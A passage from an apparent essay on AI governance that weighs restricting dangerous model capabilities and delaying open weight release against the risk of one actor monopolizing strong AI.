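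The middle arrangements depend less on such guesses because they can be combined. Several companies could each restrict access to their models' most dangerous biological functions, warn defenders about what the models find, and publish older weights once defenders have fixed the problems. That would cut much of the danger from small groups without giving any one actor control of everything. The risk of war between the leading states would remain, and the main remedies for it are agreements and inspections.

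Some mistakes are also easier to correct than others. A government can relax a restriction next year, but nobody can recall weights once thousands of people have copied them. That favours caution about releasing the few models that could help someone kill a million people, but not a permanent monopoly, because a ruler who controls the only strong AI may never let anyone relax the restriction.
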